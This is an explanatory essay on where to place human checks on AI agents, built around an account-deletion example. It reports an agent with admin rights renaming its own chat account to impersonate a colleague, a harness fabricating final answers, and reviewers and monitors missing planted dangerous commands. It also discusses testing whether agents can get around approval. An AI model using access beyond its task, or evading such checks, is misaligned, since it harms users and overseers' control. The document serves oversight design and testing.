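A customer whose account stops working will want to know who decided that and why. The manager wrote the 24-month rule, the agent chose the account, and a colleague may have clicked "approve" without opening the list. Companies and armies want people involved partly to catch errors and partly so that someone can answer for the result. The best place for human oversight may depend on which of these purposes they care about more.

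### What a check is for

In *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic distinguishes five purposes of human control and argues that they call for different arrangements.

| Purpose | Where the person belongs | Account example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wherever a person prevents the most harm | Whichever check stops the most wrong deletions |
| Responsibility | Almost any stage, if the assignment is clear | One named manager owns the project |
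| Dignity | The last decision before the harm | A person decides on each account |
| Consent and democratic engagement | Among the people affected | Customers get a warning and can object |
| Institutional stability | Wherever the public will find it reassuring | The company can say that staff supervise the agent |

The strongest argument for having a person check each action is based on dignity. Some people hold that being killed by a machine is degrading, however accurate the machine is. On most versions of this view, a person must make the final decision about each death, so careful planning cannot make up for a weapon that picks its own human targets. Dignity matters much less when the target is a radar or a dormant account, though it might matter in decisions about medical care or welfare payments.

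Institutional stability may require only the appearance of control. Davidovic's example is a backup driver who makes a self-driving car no safer but helps pedestrians trust it. A company could keep its approval prompts for the same reason, but it shouldn't then count them as a safety measure. The public may also lose that trust after the first accident in which it learns how little the approver could see.

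### Tracking and tracing

Responsibility looks easy to arrange, because a company can write anyone's name on a form. Whether it is fair to hold that person responsible is another matter. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would change accordingly.
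- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

They adapted these from a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Someone with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and still be unable to, so their behaviour doesn't respond to their reasons. Under tracing, a drunk driver is responsible for a crash, despite being in no state to drive well, because the responsibility goes back to the decision to drink.

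One of their examples of failed tracking is an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The 24-month rule has the same fault, because it detects logins instead of use. If one of the 3,000 automated customers stopped using the service, the manager's reason for keeping the account would disappear, but the agent would treat the account as before.

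Tracking doesn't require the person to be close to the action. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, thinks a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side in principle with Mark Roorda, who thought NATO's planning procedures could provide enough control. But they doubt following the procedures is enough, because a commander might complete every step and still overestimate the weapon.

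An upstream check can therefore meet both conditions. A manager who adds a clause about automated traffic to the rule makes the deletions respond to actual use, which meets the tracking condition. If the manager has also watched a rehearsal and expects to face the customers, the check meets the tracing condition too. The weak point is the agent's handling of facts. If the agent misreads a date, the system fails to track the manager's reasons in that case, however good the rule is.

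For a per-instance check, tracking depends on whether the approver would have refused if there had been a good reason to. Experimenters create that situation when they plant bad commands, so the share the approver catches roughly measures how much tracking the approver adds. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* also treats tracking as a matter of degree. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so they added very little tracking. An approver who sees only a file name also fails the tracing condition, because they can't foresee what the command will do.

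Control can also fail when the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires are split between different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will deal with them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, an agent's developers may know that it misreads old date formats, while the manager who will answer for the deletions does not, so the problem may go unfixed.

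Neither condition guarantees a good outcome. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to gain an advantage may have full control of it, and that control is why the commander is guilty.

### Davidovic's case against early and late checks

Davidovic now argues that some AI agents defeat human control at both ends. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) concerns agents built on large language models that fuse battlefield data or manage a battle. Data fusion means combining video, radar, intercepted messages and written reports into one picture. Davidovic knows of no public evidence that existing products such as Anduril's Lattice rely on such agents, but expects armed forces to adopt them because they handle messy information better than older software. The argument has four steps:

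1. Whatever else human judgement in an attack must do, it must be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. Davidovic means an ordinary explanation, made up of the factors people would mention first.
2. Why a force strikes a particular target depends mainly on the aims of the mission and on the information about possible targets and weapons.
3. When these agents do the data fusion and manage the battle, they process both the aims and the information.
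4. Human judgement is then no longer a key part of the explanation, so the presence of a person does not satisfy the requirement for human judgement and control.

Four features of the agents support the third step. They take initiative, deciding when to gather more evidence and when to ask a person. An agent might accept a less certain identification of a vehicle because it remembers that tree shade altered the colour of a similar one. They interpret information. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports "a small convoy", the agent has to decide whether the reports conflict. They form sub-goals, turning an order to keep control of the air over one sector into a list of tasks that they reorder as events unfold. They also carry memory between situations, so they may respond differently to two that appear identical.

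Davidovic answers three objections, one of which is that people exercise judgement earlier, when they develop, test or decide to deploy the agent. She agrees that people don't need to take part in every step, but argues that after so much reinterpretation, neither the developer's nor the commander's intent could explain a particular outcome well enough.

Another objection is that people could monitor the agent as it works. Davidovic thinks the agent makes too many decisions for that, so the monitor would have to be another AI system. People would then be judging whether the monitor worked properly rather than whether a truck is a lawful target. She leaves open whether this could be enough.

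The last objection is that a person still approves the strike. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor whose police file says the suspect owns the type of gun used in the crime, but leaves out a video proving the suspect was elsewhere. If the prosecutor charges this innocent person, the main explanation is the police officer's omission. Likewise, when someone approves a mistaken strike using only the facts an agent selected, their approval explains little of the mistake.

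The comparison is persuasive for approvers who see only the agent's account. But the usual remedy for a bad police file is to give the prosecutor access to the evidence, and an approver could likewise open the original database entry or a recent satellite image. This would be impractical for thousands of targets an hour but practical for a few important ones.

### How far is too far?

The weakest step in the argument is the conclusion that an early decision is too far from its outcome. Davidovic calls the question of distance one of the most important in the debate but doesn't say how to measure it. Her test is whether human intent can explain the outcome, and the answer depends on what needs explaining.

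The manager's decision to get rid of unused accounts explains why the company deleted any at all. It also explains the category error, in which the company deleted the automated customers because the manager's rule counted only logins. But it does little to explain the instance error, in which the agent misread a date and deleted a customer who had logged in a year earlier.

Davidovic mostly asks why a force hit one target rather than another. If investigators instead asked why the force was attacking vehicles in a crowded town, they would look first at the commander's orders. So her argument is much stronger against the claim that an early decision controls each choice of target than against the claim that it controls the kind of attack.

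She could reply that the agent reworks the orders too. If an agent took "remove unused accounts" to mean "save storage space" and deleted the largest ones, the manager's decision would no longer explain even which category of accounts was deleted. But the existence of sub-goals doesn't show that this happens often, since an agent may divide a job into steps and still preserve the job's purpose.

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a way to find out. Operators write typical orders and record what they mean by each, testers add misleading context, and the agent's interpretations are compared with the record. The score is

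IAS = 1 − (1/N) Σ dᵢ

where N is the number of orders and dᵢ is the distance between the intended and actual meaning of order i, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. If an agent understands 19 orders perfectly and gets one completely wrong, it scores 0.95. That would be a poor result if the one order was to stop firing, so the average needs a list of failures beside it. Sahoo illustrates the proposal with an invented drone mission, which provides no evidence about how real agents would score.

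Some early decisions leave the agent nothing to interpret. If ordinary software stops the deletions at 500 a day, the person who chose that limit is a large part of why the agent deleted 500 accounts and not 40,000. Davidovic recommends better testing and controls that a language model does not interpret. She considers a ban on these agents unrealistic, but wants governments to stop treating human judgement as the main safeguard where it cannot be effective.

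Human organisations also put distance between a decision and its result. A general relies on analysts who choose the evidence, interpret orders and remember earlier battles. With an analyst, unlike an agent, the choice of target can be traced to another person's judgement, and an investigator can question that person. This matters for responsibility and perhaps for dignity. For safety alone, the better choice is whichever of the two makes fewer serious mistakes.

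### Giving the agent reasons in advance

Baum and colleagues agree with Davidovic that a person can't follow everything an agent does, but they still defend early human direction. They propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It contains the purposes of the job, limits on what the agent may do, the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision back. The person then inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

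In the example of the research leader's correspondence, the agent also declines meetings on her behalf. Each refusal makes sense, because the slot is taken or the request came late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away far more students than journalists or collaborators. The leader cares about supervising students and would object if she saw the pattern, but she might approve each refusal if the agent asked. She has to tell the agent beforehand that supervising students matters to her, or discover the pattern afterwards.

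Such an agenda is useful because the agent can interpret it, though Davidovic treats that ability as a threat to the commander's intent. An agent that applied the 24-month rule mechanically would delete the accounts of all 3,000 automated customers. One that knew the purpose was to remove accounts nobody used might notice their traffic and ask about it. But the same freedom could lead the agent to a purpose the manager never had, so whether interpretation improves tracking depends on how well the agent does it.

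Baum and colleagues also explain why the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm that nobody could have foreseen. They call this strict moral answerability. "Strict" means it applies even without fault, and "answerability" means others can demand an explanation, which is different from deserving blame. If the agent exposes a confidential manuscript in a way that no earlier case had suggested, the research leader owes her colleague an explanation, which may be that her precautions were reasonable.

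Shoemaker, a philosopher of responsibility, objects that people can't be answerable for harm they had no opportunity to prevent. Baum and colleagues reply that the person who set the agent's agenda did have an opportunity, because she could have taken precautions against that type of harm when she set it. If she wrote the agenda carelessly or never inspected the results, she may also deserve blame. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, its provider must answer for the harm. She and the provider may both be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's.

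This fills a gap in Davidovic's test, because someone can owe an explanation for an outcome that their own decision doesn't explain. But it works better for responsibility than for the other purposes. If an autonomous weapon kills someone, the family may get an answer from the commander and still not accept that a person made the decision. Having someone to question also doesn't make the next error less likely, unless expecting questions makes that person more careful.

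The practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Baum and colleagues accept that a written agenda can produce documents and inspection records that change nothing. They also think current agents probably don't meet their conditions, which include letting people check behaviour against the agenda and pass on revisions reliably. They say organisations should delay using high-risk agents that need this kind of oversight but can't support it.

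### When the approver takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who have little control over an automated system but take the blame when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person similarly protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's cases include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room did not directly show the level of cooling water, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error on its front page. The operators had made the accident worse, but managers had also ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, and designers had built a misleading control room.

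Rules can make this outcome almost automatic. Regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the plane until it crashed, killing 228 people. Under the certification rules, the autopilot had not failed, so only the pilots could have failed. Yet Airbus already knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the sensors on other planes.

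An approval prompt can do the same for an AI agent. If the product's job is to show a request and wait, it has worked correctly once someone clicks "yes", and the log contains that person's name. Elish describes a 2015 Tesla proposal under which a driver would approve an automatic lane change with the turn signal. The car would change lanes itself, but the driver's use of the signal would make it easy to say that the driver chose to do so.

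Elish's one counterexample suggests why people who answer approval prompts risk being blamed. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that no dose had been delivered. Press reports blamed the computer. The machine's operators had no way to detect the fault, and investigators had worked on the problem for months before the public heard of it. An approver who was shown the command, even an obscure one, looks much more like someone who could have prevented the harm.

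These few famous accidents were chosen to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators take unfair blame. Some of the operators also made real mistakes. Still, the cases are a strong objection to Davidovic's earlier suggestion that even an arbitrary assignment of control may serve the purpose of responsibility if it is clear. A clear assignment establishes whom to blame, but tracing also requires someone who understands the system. A junior employee who confirms 40,000 deletions from a list of file names can be blamed for them but lacks that understanding.

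Checking the goal or category instead of each action doesn't remove this danger. A manager whose employer insists on using an agent, dictates the rule and allows no time to inspect the results is in much the same position as the employee. Strict answerability is meant to prevent unfairness by separating the duty to explain from blame, but angry customers and newspapers may still blame the person who has to explain.

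### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some public services, so the Act would probably cover an agent that decides who gets a loan but not one that deletes dormant accounts. It does not cover purely military systems.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversight be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely with a button or something similar. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent people.

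The article refers to a system "in use" and to a stop button, which suggests that lawmakers were thinking mainly of someone who watches and intervenes. Baum and colleagues argue that an agenda set in advance can also help meet the requirements, since it can specify when the agent must stop and hand over control. That reading seems reasonable, but an agenda would not be enough without some means of intervention. Baum and colleagues leave open whether an agent that fails their own conditions would also violate the article.

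The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the reason is the serious consequences of a wrong match. Checking each match is sensible here because a wrong match is usually an error in a single case that no general rule would reveal.

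How much the second person adds depends on how "separately" the two reviewers work. If each catches half of the wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter get past both, but if the second simply agrees with the first, half do. When two people compare the same blurred photographs, the share they miss will probably be somewhere in between. The recital, in the version published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, who may already have accepted its answer.

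The two-person rule also has a large exception. According to the article's text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second reviewer where people most need one.

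None of this applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article was postponed in 2026 and takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I.

Authorities will then have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a bank has a stop button and a trained employee beside it. To learn whether the employee would notice a wrongly refused loan, the inspector would have to show the employee examples of such refusals.

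## Choosing where to place the check and testing that it works

A manager can plan most of the checks on an agent before the agent starts. The seven-step procedure below needs rough estimates of how often errors happen, how much harm they do, and how many each check would stop. Some will be guesses at first, but the manager can later test the checks with planted errors to measure how many they stop.

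### Seven steps

1. List the stages of the job and name the person who decides at each one. If nobody has defined "unused", write that down, because the agent will then define it.
2. List the errors that could plausibly enter at each stage.
3. For each error, ask what a reviewer at that stage would have in front of them, and whether it would reveal the error.
4. Count the decisions at each stage and estimate how long a proper look at one of them takes.
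5. Mark every action that nobody could fully undo.
6. Assign each check to a fixed rule, an automated reviewer or a person.
7. When a check catches an error, correct the rule or plan that produced it and look for other cases.

The people who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs approval, because an agent that has misunderstood its job may not realise that it has anything to ask. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide that cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, leaves this decision to them rather than to the agent.

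The list of errors should go beyond the agent's own mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs, mostly from two multi-agent systems. In those two systems, the fault typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, long before the failure became visible. In ten runs, the manager agent gave the others a garbled or altered task, so they never saw the real question. A separate scan of the logs found that 26 of one system's 58 runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

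These agents only answered questions and wrote programs, and Claude, rather than a person, classified the faults. The percentages may not hold for a company's own agent, but the cases are a good reason to put the harness and handovers between agents on the list.

The runs also show why it matters what a reviewer can see. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. If a reviewer could not see an error, as with the automated traffic in the account example, adding more approvals at the same stage will not help. The company has to give that reviewer the missing evidence or move the check to a stage where the error is visible.

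Counting the decisions often rules out the first plan. Someone with two hours a day for approvals can make 720 decisions at ten seconds each, or 12 at ten minutes each. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this capacity does not grow when a fleet of agents produces more work. If agents produce 300 items a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50 hours a day. The company will have to review a sample, make the items easier to check or give the agents less to do.

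To find out which of an agent's actions nobody can undo, the manager has to look beyond the agent's own files. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in to the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have removed its mistaken belief but left the renamed account in the chat system.

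Fixed rules suit anything that software can decide exactly, such as which database a command may reach. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, suggests using them instead of written instructions to the model, especially for riskier actions. It describes how the human resources director at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, issues an authorisation before each monthly payroll run. The authorisation sets which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum bank transfer. This one decision covers every payment that month. But a maximum total alone would not stop a payroll agent from swapping two people's salaries.

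An automated reviewer suits judgements that come up too often for a person to make, such as whether a command goes beyond what the user requested. People should decide questions that depend on the job's purpose or on knowledge that isn't in the data. For example, someone who knows the customers should decide whether a business that connects once a year still counts as using the service.

The final step is easy to skip. Agents responded to a problem in 34 of the 95 runs, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan was based on the same false belief as the old one. An approver who rejects one deletion without questioning the 24-month rule makes a similar mistake.

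### The expected loss

With a list of errors and possible checks, the manager can compare arrangements by their expected loss. This is the average cost of the errors that get through, plus the cost of the checking:

L = Σᵢ fᵢhᵢ Πⱼ(1 − cᵢⱼ) + R

Here fᵢ is the expected number of type i errors in the job, hᵢ is the harm each one does, cᵢⱼ is the share of those errors that check j stops, and R is the cost of review. Π multiplies the miss rates of all the checks, and Σ adds the results for all error types.

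Suppose an agent makes ten errors of one type, each costing $100, and two checks stop 50% and 80% of them. The checks miss 50% and 20%, so on average one error gets past both (10 × 0.5 × 0.2). The expected loss is $100 plus the cost of review. A category error counts as one error whose harm is the total across every instance, and f is then the probability that the rule contains the fault.

Multiplying the miss rates assumes that the misses are independent, so that an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next. This is often false when reviewers look at the same evidence. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, 10.4% of the commands got past both the human tester and the classifier, slightly more than the 9.5% expected from multiplying their miss rates, but the gap can be much larger.

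A simple precaution is to calculate the loss twice, once with the product and once with only the best check. In the example above, the best check alone would let two errors through instead of one. The true loss will usually lie between the two results.

The catch rate must also account for times when the check does not run. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. If a quarter of errors occur in such sessions, approval prompts that stop 40% of the errors they cover will stop 30% of all errors.

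Other researchers use similar calculations. In the workflow that *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) describes, one model screens work and sends doubtful items to a second model. If a share π of the items contains errors and the screen flags a share r of those, then π(1 − r) of all items are faulty and get through. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) adds the loss from errors to the cost of review to choose which stages of a long job a person should check when nobody can check them all.

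Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value. *READY or Not* (2026) instead starts with the reliability a job requires, looks for the cheapest form of oversight that achieves it, and tests that choice on new cases. For a hospital agent that orders medicines, this would work better than a formula that requires a dollar value for a poisoned patient.

### The account deletion in numbers

Reviewing all 40,000 accounts at 10 seconds each takes 111 hours. If reviewers stopped 13.6% of the wrong deletions, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, they would save 408 of the 3,000 automated customers and approve the deletion of the other 2,592. This rate is only an illustration, since those testers were reading commands and not customer records.

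Now suppose that they look at a random sample of 100 accounts, which takes 17 minutes. The 24-month rule wrongly covers 7.5% of the accounts on the list. For any one account in the sample, the probability that it belongs to an automated customer and that the reviewer objects is 0.075 × 0.136, or about 1%. The probability of at least one objection is

1 − (1 − 0.075 × 0.136)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 64%

One objection is enough to protect all 3,000 customers if the manager then asks why that customer was on the list, discovers the automated traffic and changes the rule. Spending 111 hours rejecting accounts one by one protects 408.

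The sample works because the error is common. If the agent has misread just one customer's date, the sample has a 0.25% chance of including that customer and about a 0.03% chance of catching the mistake. Even the full review would catch it only 13.6% of the time. If the agent has misread 400 dates, the sample has a 13% chance of catching an error. A sample of 100 drawn only from the 2,000 accounts with dates in the old format would have a 94% chance.

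The 64% also assumes that objections are independent from one account to the next. Suppose instead that 13.6% of reviewers know about the automated interface and would object to any customer who uses it, while the rest would never object. A random sample of 100 accounts almost certainly includes some customers who use the interface, so the chance of an objection is about 13.6%, and reviewing 10,000 accounts would hardly raise it. The company would gain much more by showing every reviewer the traffic records than by enlarging the sample.

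The manager also needs costs to compare whole arrangements. Suppose that a wrong deletion costs $200 and an hour of review costs $50. The manager thinks there is a 20% chance that the rule wrongly covers 3,000 customers, and expects four isolated misread dates. There is also a 1% chance that the agent will delete the accounts before anyone has exported their records, which would cost $500,000. All these figures are invented.

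| Arrangement | Category errors | Instance errors | Execution errors | Review | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $120,000 | $800 | $5,000 | $0 | $125,800 |
| Approve every account | $103,680 | $691 | $4,320 | $5,556 | $114,247 |
| Quick sample of 100 | $43,200 | $800 | $5,000 | $14 | $49,014 |
| Careful sample, script review and sandbox | $12,000 | $800 | $250 | $217 | $13,267 |

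In the second row, approvers stop 13.6% of each kind of error but never question the rule. In the third, the manager corrects the rule after the first objection. In the last, a reviewer spends two minutes on each of 100 accounts with the traffic records on screen, then an hour on the deletion script. A sandbox keeps the agent out of the live database during the rehearsal. These checks are assumed to stop 90% of category errors and 95% of execution errors. The 90% allows for faults that traffic records would not reveal, such as a legal duty to keep the accounts.

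The ranking depends partly on the guessed chance that the rule is faulty. If that chance is 2% instead of 20%, doing nothing costs $17,800 and approving every account costs $20,935, so the approvals cost more than they save. The quick sample costs $10,134 and the combined checks cost $2,467.

The table also leaves out the time spent on false alarms. If reviewers wrongly refused to delete 3% of the roughly 37,000 accounts that really are unused, someone would have to recheck about 1,110 accounts, which would take more than 90 hours at five minutes each.

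Checking each action can still be worthwhile. A per-instance check pays for itself if the chance of an error, times the harm, times the catch rate, is greater than the cost of looking. For an isolated misread date, the expected saving is 0.0001 × $200 × 0.136, or about a quarter of a cent, while ten seconds of review costs 14 cents. But suppose an agent makes two $50,000 payments a day, one payment in 500 is wrong, and a ten-minute check stops 60% of the wrong ones. Each check then prevents an average loss of $60 and costs about $8, so the company should check every payment.

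### If the company can undo the deletion

Suppose the agent first disables the accounts and deletes them 90 days later. A customer who loses access can complain and get it back. Suppose also that each wrongly disabled account costs the company $5 instead of $200, and that running the script against the wrong database costs only $10,000 because the records still exist.

Having no checks would then cost only $3,120. Approving every account would cost $8,251, because the approvers would spend $5,556 worth of time to prevent about $424 of harm. The quick sample would reduce the expected loss to $1,214, and the combined checks would reduce it to $542. Both are still worthwhile, but choosing between them matters much less than it did when the deletion was permanent.

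The best time for a human to decide also moves to just before the permanent deletion, when the manager can use 90 days of complaints and failed connections as evidence.

The waiting period has to be long enough for the problem to appear. A business that connects once a year to prepare its tax return might not notice a disabled account for 11 months. With a 90-day wait, the agent could delete that account before the customer noticed. The manager could find out how often automated customers connect and set the wait accordingly, or have someone contact those who connect rarely.

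### Testing a check with planted errors

A catch rate from someone else's experiment is only a starting point. A company can measure its own by planting errors in the work its reviewers see and counting how many they stop. Mitchell and colleagues call these planted errors canaries, and suggest that a company could give a reviewer who misses one a break, a different task or more training.

The planted errors should look like real ones. A tester could take a genuine request and change one detail, such as the database address, or slip a known automated customer into the list for approval. Reviewers would more easily notice a command to erase the whole disk, so planting one would make the check look better than it is. The harness also has to make the request harmless, for example by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did.

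The people who built the check should not choose all the faults used to test it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions to test Anthropic's automated reviewer. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the reviewer, and Apollo then tested it on a separate set that Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The separate set made it possible to tell whether the reviewer had improved generally or only on the attacks Apollo had shared.

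Testers should plant the errors at random points throughout a session, because a reviewer may be much less careful by the fiftieth request. The errors should also be rare, or reviewers will learn to expect them. If one request in 200 contains a planted error, the company needs 10,000 requests to plant 50 errors. Ten reviewers who each answer 100 requests a day would take ten working days to get through them.

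Suppose the reviewers catch seven of the 50. That is 14%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well, is about 7% to 26%. This is enough to show that the company should not rely mainly on these reviewers, but not whether a new screen has raised the catch rate from 14% to 20%. Catching 70 out of 500 would narrow the interval to about 11% to 17%. Comparing early and late errors is harder because each group has only half the cases. If reviewers caught five of 25 early errors and two of 25 late ones, the difference could easily be due to chance.

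The test has to count false alarms too, so it should include some requests that look unusual but are sound. If reviewers stop 60% of errors and refuse 5% of sound requests, and one real request in 1,000 is wrong, then out of 10,000 requests they will stop six errors and refuse about 500 sound ones. At ten minutes each, those refusals will take about 83 hours to sort out. Whether the check is worth that time depends on how much harm the six errors would have done.

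The "one in 1,000" figure has to come from a careful audit of ordinary work. *Jev-LiteMAS* warns that the share of errors in a test doesn't show how common errors are in practice, because the testers chose that share.

A good test also checks whether anyone who spots the planted automated customer asks if the rule covers others. Otherwise, a reviewer can pass the test by rejecting that one deletion, even though nobody has corrected the rule.

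Fixed rules and automated reviewers need testing as well. A tester could send a command to the live database during a rehearsal and confirm that the sandbox blocks it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends regularly testing whether an agent can get around its safeguards, including human approval.

Planted errors can understandably make staff uneasy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge performance. A company could tell reviewers that it plants errors and report results only for the whole team. Reviewers who know about the errors might be more alert than usual, which would inflate the result of a one-off test but would be useful if the company keeps planting errors.

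### Warning signs between tests

Tests with planted errors take weeks, so a company also needs cheaper signs that a check may have stopped working. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. It also suggests looking for individual reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Combined with the signs that Mitchell and colleagues list, this gives several things to watch for:

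- Reviewers approve almost everything, or disagree with the agent less and less often.
- They answer faster than anyone could read the request.
- Complicated requests take them no longer than simple ones.
- They don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.

Very short decision times are stronger evidence that reviewers aren't reading requests than a high approval rate is. Most people need nearly a minute to read a 200-word script, so a reviewer who approves a new one after four seconds has not read it. If reviewers start spending less time on each request and the requests haven't become easier, the company should run a planted-error test soon.

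Companies also collect reassuring figures that reveal very little. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that the amount of code passing through human approval does not show how closely people looked, how many defects escaped or whether approval changed any decision. A log of changes to the rules would be more useful. If six months of reviews have not led anyone to correct a rule or plan, either the rules are very good or the reviewers are not finding much.

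These measures become less useful once reviewers know that managers track them. A reviewer can lower a suspiciously high approval rate by refusing a few harmless requests, or lengthen a short decision time by leaving the window open. Catching a realistic planted error is harder to fake.

### How the procedure compares with official guidance

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report recommends human decisions at points chosen by risk and reversibility, and allows organisations to combine approval, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight. It says developers should build ways for an agent to pause and ask, the organisation using the agent should choose which methods to combine, and whoever runs a multi-agent system should keep oversight consistent across the agents.

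This agrees with most of the procedure, and the division of responsibilities is a useful addition to its first step. But the Consensus is a set of principles, so a manager who follows it still has to decide whether to spend an afternoon on the rule, the script or a sample of accounts.

IMDA's framework is more specific, calling for human approval of high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything else the user wants to be asked about. The account deletion is irreversible, so someone would have to approve it. But the choice of 24 months is not an action by the agent, so a company could satisfy this part of the framework without anyone reviewing that choice. The framework also recommends setting limits on agents in advance and letting people edit complex plans, but neither measure ensures that anyone asks which customers never log in.

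IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear, with information such as the level of risk or a confidence score instead of long logs or raw data. That is sensible for most requests, but the approver sometimes needs a piece of raw data, such as the original entry behind the misread date. Asking what would reveal each error identifies the few raw entries worth including.

Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the framework's examples, shows how a sensible scheme can easily go wrong in the details. By default, CodeBuddy asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval of a shell command is permanent for that project or command. Shell commands can do more damage, so it would be safer for their approval to expire first. CodeBuddy does ask again if a later command looks suspicious, which reduces the risk but relies on software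 to recognise the danger.

The procedure should adopt IMDA's rule that the system refuses an action by default when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

The Singapore Consensus also recommends graduated autonomy, in which an organisation relaxes its approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Zhu and Cai propose a stricter version that lets an agent do more only where evidence shows that people or software can detect its failures, recover safely and keep effective control.

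Reliability is hard to measure. If a company counts an action as correct because a reviewer approved it, careless reviewers will make the agent look reliable, and the company will then remove the check for the wrong reason. It needs to audit actions against independent evidence, such as the database's records.

The audit also has to be large. If the company checks 300 randomly chosen actions and finds no errors, it has shown only that the error rate is below 1%, with about 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 actions without an error. It could collect that many for routine file edits but probably never for permanent deletions of customer databases, so a person should still decide on those deletions even after a long run of successes.
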